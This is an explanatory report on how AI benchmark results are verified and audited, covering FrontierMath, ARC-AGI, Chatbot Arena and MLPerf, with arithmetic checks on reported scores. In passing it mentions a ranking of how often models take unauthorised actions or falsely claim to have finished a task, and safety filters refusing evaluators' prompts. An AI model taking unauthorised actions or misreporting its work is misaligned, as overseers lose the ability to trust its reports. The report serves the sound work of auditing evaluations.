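Epoch AI tests every model on SWE-bench Verified under similar conditions, but the tasks are public, so developers can train on them. Some benchmark owners keep most of their tasks secret and run the models themselves. A developer then can't choose which tasks to skip or which run to report, and its model should not have seen the tasks. Readers have to trust the owner instead of the developer, because hardly anyone else can see the tasks or the full logs.

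Epoch AI holds and runs FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation does the same with ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles.

### OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems

Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems for the benchmark, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the original version had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. Epoch published 12 as examples and kept the other 338 private. A model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer.

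When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, it didn't disclose that OpenAI had paid for it. Its contract required OpenAI's permission for that, which came only shortly before OpenAI announced its model o3 in December. Epoch then named OpenAI as a partner but did not explain what OpenAI had received in return. The arrangement became widely known after a forum post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, and Epoch set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

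- OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them.
- It has the statements and solutions, except for a holdout of 50 problems, for which it gets only the statements.
- Epoch can test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

The last term is awkward for an audit because an outsider who wants to read the commissioned problems needs the consent of a company whose models Epoch tests on them.

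Many of the mathematicians had not known about the arrangement. In *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025), Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu explains that the contract restricted what Epoch could disclose. But Epoch acknowledges in its clarification that it was free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

Epoch also had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports. None of these accounts contains evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. But an auditor can't inspect a verbal agreement, and a developer could benefit from the solutions without training on them, for example by using them to choose between prompts or checkpoints.

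The holdout offers some protection. Epoch has to send problem statements to OpenAI's servers to test OpenAI models there, so it could not have kept the statements from OpenAI for long. It can withhold the solutions, although OpenAI could pay mathematicians to work them out.

Epoch can compare a model's score on the 50 holdout problems with its score on the rest. If OpenAI's models did much worse on the holdout and other companies' models did not, that would suggest OpenAI had used the solutions. The check is fairly weak because, for a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points. Epoch was still finalizing the holdout when it published the clarification, so the holdout can't have protected the score that OpenAI had announced in December.

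### Why o3's score fell from 25% to 10%

That score was just over 25%, when most rival models solved around 2% of the problems. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that Epoch published its own results for o3 on 18 April 2025, in which the released model solved only about 10%.

The two tests differed in at least three ways. First, OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model. According to TechCrunch, ARC Prize, which had also tested that version, called the released o3 "a different model", with less computing power at every setting. Second, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had attributed the 25% score to "aggressive" use of computing during the test, as Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. Third, OpenAI seems to have used an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

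The larger problem set probably can't explain the whole gap. A model that solved 25% of the 180 problems solved 45. If Epoch kept all of those in the new set, it would score 45/290, or 15.5%, even if it failed every added problem. Ten problems had become public examples by then. If all ten were among the 45 and were excluded, the minimum would still be about 12%.

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a similar gap for the smaller o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch 11%. This suggests that OpenAI's harness and computing budget generally produced higher scores than Epoch's, regardless of what else changed in o3 before its release.

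BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matches Epoch's. People who remembered only the 25% therefore saw a bigger drop than OpenAI's full results implied.

Epoch took no part in OpenAI's runs and could only list possible reasons for the difference. Its test showed what customers could expect from the released model under Epoch's settings. Epoch would have needed OpenAI's logs to check the December figure, and access to the preview model to repeat it.

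### Errors in 42% of the problems

In May 2026, Epoch added a notice to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share with errors at 42%:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
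| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

An earlier correction shows how such an error can affect a score. The statement of one public example contained a mistake, and several models had correctly answered the problem as written. Their answers presumably didn't match the answer key, so the grader would have marked them wrong.

Scores rose after the June corrections, while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts. GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4, for example, rose from about 35% to about 72.5%, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the marketing firm Digital Applied.

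The corrections alone probably don't explain all of that rise. A score of 35% is about 17 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the old version. If GPT-5.5 also solved all 12 corrected problems, its score would be 29 of the 41 remaining private problems, or 71%. The newer run may have used different settings, or its higher score may be partly luck.

Scores from the two versions therefore can't be reliably compared. If an old model scored 35% on the first version and a new one scores 70% on the second, the new one may be no better. Epoch has retested some notable models on the corrected problems, but older models it hasn't retested can't be compared fairly with the latest ones. Both of o3's figures come from the uncorrected problems.

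The errors lasted for a year and a half, partly because few people could read the problems. Mathematicians outside Epoch and OpenAI had only 12 FrontierMath problems to examine. By contrast, anyone could look up the faulty SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI published as examples.

Puzzles that ordinary people can solve are easier to check. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public attempted each task in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of ARC Prize's benchmark, and that ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two people solved. A task with a serious mistake would be unlikely to meet that requirement.

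### What ARC Prize means by "verified"

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a model receives a puzzle and returns a grid as its answer. In ARC-AGI-3, it plays unfamiliar two-dimensional games and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize keeps its tasks in three sets:

| Set | Who can see the tasks | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research and practice |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize, and the model providers' servers during a test | Verified scores for commercial models |
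| Private | A small number of trusted parties | ARC Prize's competition |

For a verified score, ARC Prize itself runs the model on the semi-private set. A public configuration file lists the reasoning level and the limit on how much text the model can process. By default the model can't run code, and ARC Prize never turns on web search, which could leak the tasks. It runs each test only once. A run may cost at most $10,000, and the provider must agree not to store the tasks afterwards (zero data retention).

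ARC Prize must also publish a result within 30 days of the test or, for an unreleased model, within 30 days of the model's release. Sponsors can't delay publication. If ARC Prize leaves out one of a model's reasoning levels, its policy requires an explanation.

Independent teams can submit open-source systems, though ARC Prize verifies only a few. Its staff read the code, run it on the semi-private set, and compare the score with the team's score on the public tasks. The two scores must be within 10 percentage points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. If the public score is much higher, the team may have tuned its system to the public tasks.

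"Verified" therefore means that ARC Prize obtained the score itself, under its own settings, on tasks the developer was not supposed to have. The label doesn't cover how the developer trained the model or whether the developer later released that same model.

The preview of o3 was the first model to show both limits. In December 2024, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet announced that it had scored 75.7% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing (statement reproduced in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had trained the preview on the benchmark's public training set, which is a legitimate use of public tasks, and the semi-private tasks were still new to the model. But practice on similar puzzles gives a model an advantage, so the score is weaker evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

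The 75.7% and 87.5% scores were genuine, but customers never received the system that produced them. ARC Prize pointed out that the released o3 was a different model with less computing power.

### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

OpenAI's models initially did badly on ARC-AGI-3, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributed part of this to ARC Prize's harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see recent moves and brief notes, but it had to work out much of the game again on each move.

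OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning between moves and used "compaction", which replaces a long conversation with a summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran this test itself, so neither figure is a verified score.

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in both ways. Its standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses the provider's own features for managing the conversation, in this case saved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games:

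| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

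The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number that people needed, so a model that solves a game slowly loses points. These percentages are therefore not shares of games completed. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with other models, because those models used the same interface. It is far above GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. An auditor would still confirm that both models had the same version of the standard harness, since OpenAI's July description of it differs somewhat from ARC Prize's September description.

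The 99.9% shows what Astra can do with features available to any customer through OpenAI's programming interface. It isn't comparable to Sol's 7.8%, though many people compared the two. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site made this mistake in its launch coverage. OpenAI's July experiment suggests that Sol would also have scored much higher with the Provider Adapter.

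The 99.9% also doesn't show that Astra beats rivals that use harnesses built for them. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia.

Both sides have a reasonable case. ARC Prize wants a common interface and believes that a future AI with general, human-level intelligence should succeed with it. The objection to standard harnesses on SWE-bench Verified applies here too, since OpenAI trained its models to keep their reasoning. Under its policy, ARC Prize also aims to test people and models by the same procedure. A person playing a game remembers what they were thinking one move earlier, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test in that respect. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores with clear labels.

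The headline 62.7% comes from a run at the highest reasoning effort, and the 99.9% from a run at a lower one. At the highest effort in both harnesses, the gap is about 36 points instead of 37, a difference that hardly matters here. Each headline figure is also the best of six single runs, which slightly favours the model. OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6%, according to TNW, which matches the run at the highest effort. The published version gave a figure above 99.9%.

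Neither score shows that Astra has general, human-level intelligence, and ARC Prize explicitly makes no such claim. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real-world work.

### How far readers can trust the owner

Every run in the table cost more than ARC Prize's limit of $10,000, and some cost nearly five times that limit. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also states that it shows only systems below the limit. ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't explain the exception. An auditor would count this as a deviation unless ARC Prize had recorded a change to the rule beforehand. The exception doesn't cast doubt on the scores, but a developer would have reason to complain if ARC Prize had refused to test its model because of cost.

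The 12 runs cost nearly $360,000 in total at retail prices, a large sum for a small non-profit. ARC Prize accepts donations and computing credits from AI companies. In late 2025, it announced that five of them were sponsoring ARC-AGI-3. Under its policy, sponsors get no access to hidden tasks and no say over methods, and staff with an interest in a company must stay out of decisions about its models. The report on Astra doesn't state who paid for the runs. Money could influence the results even if nobody interferes with the scoring, because a model can have more runs if its developer provides credits.

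Developers have paid Epoch to test models as well as to write problems. xAI paid it to evaluate Grok 4, and Epoch kept the right to publish whatever it found. Grok 4 solved one of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, or 2%, so the payment evidently didn't lead to a flattering result. But connection errors affected eight other problems, and Epoch generally marked these as wrong. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, its score would have been 19%.

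Every test also exposes the hidden tasks. The 12 runs of Astra each sent semi-private games to OpenAI's servers. ARC Prize relies on the no-storage agreements and on releasing a new version of the benchmark roughly every year, but its policy doesn't mention inspecting providers' systems. ARC Prize also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of a leak. This check can't reveal a leak when a model scores close to 100% on both sets, because the gap disappears whether or not tasks have leaked.

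Strict rules on data storage can leave important models untested. Anthropic required users of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, the company needed the data to detect new kinds of attack and would not train on it. The newsletter article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms. When Astra came out in September, Willison noted that Fable 5 still had no published score on ARC-AGI-3. Epoch dealt with a similar concern by running DeepSeek-V3.2 through another hosting company. That host produced so many errors that Epoch tested the model on a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1 to 3.

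A benchmark's owner also can't always tell which model answered. Anthropic's safety filters blocked some prompts that evaluators sent to Fable 5, and in some setups an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the evaluation company Vals AI recorded a score of 93.18% when it counted the older model's answers and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures. Evaluators who used Anthropic's coding tool had to search separate log entries to find where the model had switched.

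The private set avoids most of these problems because contestants hand their systems to the owner, who keeps the tasks. Companies are unlikely to hand over their most valuable models this way, though protected hardware might eventually keep both the models and the tasks secret.

Outsiders can check only part of each owner's work. ARC Prize publishes its code, models' answers to public tasks and game replays, and Epoch publishes logs for its public problems. ARC Prize's academic panel, which currently has three members, reviews the general method, not each result. The panel could also privately examine a random sample of the hidden tasks and run logs whenever a model sets a record. Epoch could invite a similar panel to examine FrontierMath, but it would need OpenAI's permission to show the panel the commissioned problems.

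Epoch AI has since tried a test that depends less on secrecy. Models attempt mathematical problems that nobody had solved, taken from a public list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. There is no answer key to leak, although a solution published later could end up in a new model's training data. For solutions from its own attempts, Epoch links to the transcript and to a proof that a computer can check, where these have been published. Outsiders can then check the proof without relying on Epoch, and can read in the transcript how the model found it.

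## Chatbot Arena and Llama 4: the tested model was not the released one

On Chatbot Arena, members of the public write the questions and decide which answer is better, so the site needs no secret tasks or answer key. Researchers at Berkeley and other universities launched the site in May 2023. It has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. When developers announce a model, they often quote its rating on the site. In April 2025, Meta quoted a rating for a version of Llama 4 that it didn't release.

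### How votes become ratings

A user types a prompt and sees answers from two models whose names are hidden. The user then votes for one answer or declares a tie, which completes a "battle". The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which means that it looks for the set of ratings that best predicts who won. On the usual scale, the predicted chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

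A model rated 20 points above another should win about 53% of their battles, not counting ties, and a model rated 100 points above should win about 64%. Each rating has a margin of error that shrinks as votes accumulate.

The evaluation population has four parts:

| Part | Who chooses it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Visitors | People may ask for things that a model's customers rarely need |
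| Voters | Volunteers | They may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one |
| Battles | The arena, which pairs the models and filters suspicious votes | Some models may appear far more often than others |
| Models | Developers, who decide what to submit | The public may see only the best of several versions |

An arena's ranking can depend on which votes it excludes. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research at MIT and IBM in which removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first. In both votes, the leader had unexpectedly lost to a much weaker model. An auditor would therefore want the arena's written rule for excluding votes, dated before anyone saw the ranking.

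### Meta's experimental Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Ahmed Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, wrote a post praising the Maverick model's performance for its cost and citing an "experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417". That rating put Maverick second on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* reproduces the post and reports the ranking. Willison then added a correction because he had missed that the experimental version was not the model Meta had released.

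LMArena responded two days after the release, saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the battles, promised to test the released version, and said it would change its policies. Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", according to a copy of a Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev (*Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*).

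The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the released Maverick ranked 32nd by 12 April. It cautions that score differences between models are often marginal, so a fall of 30 places can look more dramatic than it is.

Meta had disclosed that the rating belonged to an experimental chat version, but readers could easily miss this, as Willison did. The rating seems to have been genuine, as with the o3 preview on ARC-AGI, but it wasn't for the model people could download. The arena shares some of the blame. It later said it had always published results only for publicly available models, and by that rule it should not have listed the experimental Maverick.

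### Twenty-seven private variants

Three weeks later, researchers from Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a wider study of the site. It combined several sources that covered about two million battles and 243 models. The paper discloses that Cohere's own models compete on the leaderboard.

Public data left out unreleased models, so the team used an automated browser to collect 5,864 battles between January and March 2025. In these battles, the team asked the anonymous models for their identity and who had trained them. The arena discards votes when a response reveals a model's identity, so these questions didn't affect the ratings. The site showed each model's codename, and the team assigned a codename to a company if the model's answers consistently named that company.

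The team attributed 27 codenames on the main leaderboard to Meta, all in the month before Llama 4's release, and 10 to Google. It found another 16 Meta variants on the leaderboard for models that handle images. It found no codenamed models from academic laboratories.

The count is approximate because models sometimes misstate who made them, and 14 codenames remained unidentified. Two codenames can also refer to the same model, as happened when Singh and colleagues submitted one of Cohere's models twice as an experiment. They had no access to the private variants' final ratings, so they couldn't show how much Meta gained or whether the experimental Maverick was the best of the 27.

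The arena also showed some models much more often than others. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the highest share for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. More battles make a model's rating more precise and give its developer more of the public's prompts, which it can use for training.

To estimate the value of those prompts, the team trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 arena prompts, the model won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model when trained without arena data and 49.9% when trained with 70% arena data. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so the arena data seems to have fitted the model to arena users' requests without improving its general knowledge.

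Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the arena's code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on old prompts. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through while the mix of tasks changed was enough to reorder the ranking.

### Why the best of several ratings is too high

A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best rating will usually overstate that variant's quality, even if every test is fair. The highest-rated variant is likely to have been lucky with its opponents, prompts and voters.

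Suppose all N of a developer's variants have a true rating of 1200, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. About two-thirds of measured ratings would then fall between 1190 and 1210. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest measured rating will average 1200 plus 10 times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. That expected maximum is 0 for one draw, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27.

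| Variants tested | Average best rating, standard error 10 | Chance that the best reaches 1220 | Average best rating, standard error 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 | 2% | 1200 |
| 10 | 1215 | 21% | 1208 |
| 27 | 1220 | 46% | 1210 |

A standard error of 10 is realistic for a new model with about 1,000 votes. IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports an October 2026 leaderboard whose top model has a margin of error of ±9 points after 4,892 votes. That implies a standard error of about 4.6, which would rise to about 10 with a fifth as many votes. On that leaderboard, an extra 20 points would move the 30th-place model up to about ninth.

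Singh and colleagues prove that the bias occurs even if the ratings aren't normally distributed. If F(x) is the chance that one measured rating is at most x, the chance that all N ratings are at most x is F(x)^N, which is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) is between 0 and 1. The average of the best rating therefore exceeds the average of a single rating by the integral of F(x) − F(x)^N, which is positive if the ratings vary at all.

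"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a test on Chatbot Arena itself, in which two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about ±21 points, so a 17-point gap is well within ordinary noise. A developer who always published the higher of two such ratings would gain about six points on average.

Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version. Picking that version selects partly for quality and partly for luck.

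### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this, and several of its points hold up.

LMArena rightly objects that the paper's claimed gain of 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another, but more variants should produce a larger gain. Either figure would require much more variation than the site's margins of error suggest, unless the variants also differ in quality.

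The bias is small but real. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The method in the table also gives 11 points if the standard error is 4.9, which is plausible for 3,000 votes. But when LMArena tested a model before release, it used to announce the model after only 2,000 votes, and at that stage 27 variants would still give a gain of about 12 points.

The reply adds that new votes soon remove the bias. If a model enters with 1,000 votes and a rating that is 20 points too high by chance, another 9,000 votes will cut the error to about two points. But by then the developer has already used the first rating in its launch announcement.

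LMArena is also right that the two identical models' margins of error overlap, so the site did not treat them as different. But that overlap doesn't rebut the complaint about selection, which depends on this kind of noise.

The dispute over open models' share of battles is mostly about definitions. LMArena puts the share at 40.9% and criticises the paper for putting it at 8.8%. The paper now gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models whose developers publish only the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). These add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

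The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% gain. LMArena points out that an AI judge, not human voters, decided those comparisons. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard rankings closely match those on the arena, but a model trained on arena prompts could still improve more on one than on the other. The experiment makes it likely that training on arena data raises a model's arena rating, but it doesn't show by how many points.

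LMArena's defence of its private testing is weaker. It says any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024. But in the same reply, it promises to "explicitly state" in a future policy that developers may test several variants. The paper was therefore right that LMArena had not stated this permission clearly, and developers who didn't know about it couldn't use it. LMArena adds that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, more than for OpenAI or xAI, but this comparison leaves out Meta and Google. It doesn't dispute the count of 27, and it confirms that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

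### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An endpoint is the online address through which software sends prompts to a model. Anyone who can get answers from two endpoints can test whether they appear to serve the same model, without seeing the weights. Gao and colleagues' *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as the standard statistical problem of testing whether two samples come from the same distribution.

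For Llama 4, an auditor could have run the released weights on their own computers as the reference:

1. Choose a varied set of prompts and send each one to both models several times, with the same settings.
2. Measure the similarity of each pair of answers to the same prompt, for example as the share of positions where they have the same character.
3. Add the average similarity within the first sample to the average within the second, then subtract twice the average similarity between the samples.
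4. Shuffle the labels that show which answer came from which model, recalculate, and repeat this a thousand times.

Suppose answers from the reference match each other at 30% of positions, answers from the other endpoint match each other at 32%, and answers from different endpoints match at 24%. Step 3 then gives 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.24 = 0.14, whereas the result would be close to zero if the models were the same. If only four of the thousand shuffles give 0.14 or more, the P value is about 0.005, and the auditor can be fairly confident that the endpoints differ.

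*DiFR* (2025) describes another method, by Zhu and colleagues, that needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. For each prompt, the auditor typically generates 100 answers with the reference model, then scores these and the endpoint's answer using the reference model's word probabilities. If the endpoint runs the reference model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank among the 101. This method would suit the battles that LMArena published, because the experimental Maverick had answered each prompt once.

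If an endpoint's outputs differ from the released model's, the endpoint may be serving another model, or the same model with a different system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), randomness setting or numerical precision. Chatbot Arena lets developers choose a system prompt, so an auditor would need a copy of that prompt before concluding that the weights had changed.

A match is weaker evidence than a difference, because the two models may behave alike on the chosen prompts and differ on others, and the provider can swap the model the next day. Partial substitution is especially hard to catch. The expected result of step 3 depends on the square of the share of requests sent to a different model, so if an endpoint diverts a tenth of its requests, the expected result is a hundredth of what it would be if it diverted all of them. A provider could also recognise the auditor's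 account and send the auditor's prompts to the right model.

With a closed model, the auditor has no reference weights, so they can only compare two of the developer's endpoints, or old answers with new ones. If the provider reveals the random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices), the auditor can regenerate a specific answer and compare the two versions almost word for word, which makes it much harder to substitute a different model undetected.

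### The arena's rules and customers in 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a rating shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also publicly promise to release the model within two weeks of the score. If the two models differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version.

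The written confirmation is an attestation, and the policy doesn't explain how Arena would check it. But such a model must be available in Arena's direct chat, where users can choose it by name, so outsiders could save its answers before release and compare them with the public endpoint's afterwards.

Arena also marks ratings based on pre-release votes as preliminary until it has enough new votes, though its policy no longer states how many. In its 2025 reply, LMArena said it planned to require 2,000 new votes if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. A public list now records retired models.

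Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. These two recommendations would do the most to reduce selective submission, but Arena adopted neither. Developers can still test several variants anonymously, withdraw any of them, and receive the results in private.

The promise to publish voting data has also become vaguer. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* committed it to sharing all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. The 2026 policy says Arena releases "a fraction of the data collected" and that anyone can use it to audit the leaderboard. Arena may still be publishing every vote, but if it isn't, outsiders can't fully reproduce the ratings or check which votes it excluded.

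The population behind the ratings also keeps changing. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since May 2026 the ratings have included votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into battles, where prompts tend to be longer and harder. Arena found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat, so it adjusted the ratings to account for both biases. In July it recalculated several of Claude Fable 5's ratings from votes cast since the start of that month. The entry doesn't explain why, so an auditor would ask for the reason.

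Arena now also earns money from companies whose models it ranks. The academic project already had sponsors with an interest in AI, and *Chatbot Arena* (2024) acknowledges Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen Horowitz later co-led a $100 million investment in the new company, according to PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025). In a January press release, LMArena (2026) said it sold evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it worked with.

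IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元* reports that investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion by October 2026, and that Arena had reported annualised revenue of $100 million in June. In its funding announcement, Arena argued that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI and said it was taking on that role. The company had just launched a ranking of how often models take unauthorised actions or falsely claim to have finished a task.

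None of these sources contains evidence that a customer has bought a better rating. But a paying developer could benefit without tampering if it got more private tests or more battles than its rivals. An auditor could compare Arena's customer contracts with its records of who tested what. Arena could make part of that check public by publishing the number of private variants next to each new rating.

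## MLPerf Inference: auditing the tested system step by step

Meta earned its high Chatbot Arena rating with a model it didn't release. A hardware company could similarly test a faster machine than the one it sells, or tune a machine to do well only on the test. MLPerf Inference, a widely used speed test for AI hardware, has a written audit procedure that covers both. Most of the procedure's steps concern test conditions, so auditors of language model evaluations could borrow many of them.

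### What the benchmark measures

Inference means running a model that has already been trained. The industry consortium MLCommons runs the benchmark and aims to publish results about every six months, according to its *MLPerf Inference*. Companies, known as submitters, run a fixed set of AI models on their own systems and report the speed. A standard program called LoadGen sends the queries and records the times.

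The benchmark has two divisions (AIwire, 2025). In the closed division, all submitters use the same models and data, so differences in speed should come from the hardware and its software. The open division gives submitters more freedom.

Even in the closed division, submitters may store a model's numbers less precisely. This makes the model faster but can make its answers worse, so they must still reach a minimum accuracy. For some models, that minimum is 99% or 99.9% of a target figure.

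Submitters measure speed and accuracy in separate runs, so they could cheat by using a system that computes answers carefully in the accuracy run and returns quick guesses in the speed run. LoadGen doesn't normally log the answers in the speed run because, as *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) explains, logging could slow the system and distort the measurement.

### The audit in order

Jiang, in *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (last updated in October 2022), describes an audit that takes between four hours and several days:

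1. **Confidentiality.** The auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement, since the system may contain trade secrets.
2. **Access.** The auditor logs in to the system remotely or watches the submitter operate it on a shared screen.
3. **Comparison.** The auditor checks the processor, memory, accelerators (the chips that do most of the AI work), network and software against the description the company submitted.
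4. **Explanation.** The submitter explains every discrepancy in writing.
5. **Selection.** The auditor chooses which of the submitted benchmarks to rerun, or picks them at random.
6. **Rerun.** The auditor compares the new speed with the submitted one. A difference of more than 2% usually counts as material.
7. **Compliance tests.** Standard programs look for particular kinds of cheating.
8. **Code inspection.** The auditor reads the code for anything that breaks the rules.

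The audit report records each step and the submitter's responses. The auditor may also investigate anything else that looks suspicious.

That freedom matters because the submitted description can be incomplete. A May 2024 version of MLPerf's general policies requires submitters to list the number and model of the accelerators but not their clock speed. A submitter could run the chips faster than normal and still match every required entry. The sample form has an optional notes field, filled in with "I overclocked it!", but a dishonest submitter would leave the field blank.

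A shared screen gives the auditor less control than a remote login, because the submitter decides which windows to open. Even with a login, the auditor has to trust the hardware details reported by a machine that the submitter set up. The rerun offers some protection, since a slower machine falsely listed as having eight fast accelerators would be unlikely to match their speed.

Because the auditor chooses the benchmarks in step 5, the submitter can't prepare only one good demonstration. If a submitter inflated two of its ten results and the auditor picked three of the ten at random to rerun, the auditor would rerun at least one inflated result about 53% of the time.

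### The 2% threshold

If a company submitted a speed of 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second, a rerun at 9,850 (1.5% slower) would normally pass, but a rerun at 9,700 (3% slower) would need an explanation.

Other parts of MLPerf use different limits:

| Check | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rerun | 2% | A larger difference usually counts as material |
| Review before publication | 2% | The committee may let a smaller error stand if the submitter corrects it in future rounds |
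| Objection after publication | 5% | The objection concerns a breach whose correction would lower performance by more than this |
| Rerun of phone results in 2020 | 5% | The result is valid if the rerun is within this margin |

The phone figure comes from *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020), which describes a stricter process than occasional audits. Independent auditors checked every submission, including its code and logs. They reset each phone to its factory state, built and installed the test app themselves, and measured speed and accuracy again. Repeating a test this way is much easier with a phone than with a data centre. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reports that AMD submitted results for up to 512 of its accelerators in the September 2026 round. An auditor couldn't easily rebuild a system that large elsewhere.

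The two limits for breaches of the rules leave a gap. A submitter has to fix a breach that raised a result by 4% if a rival finds it during the review, but the same breach appears to be too small for a formal objection if the rival finds it a week after publication.

### Tests for stored answers

A system that stores answers can look much faster than it is. LoadGen picks queries at random and can pick the same one repeatedly. If it makes k picks from a set of m queries, the expected number of different queries is

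m × (1 − (1 − 1/m)^k).

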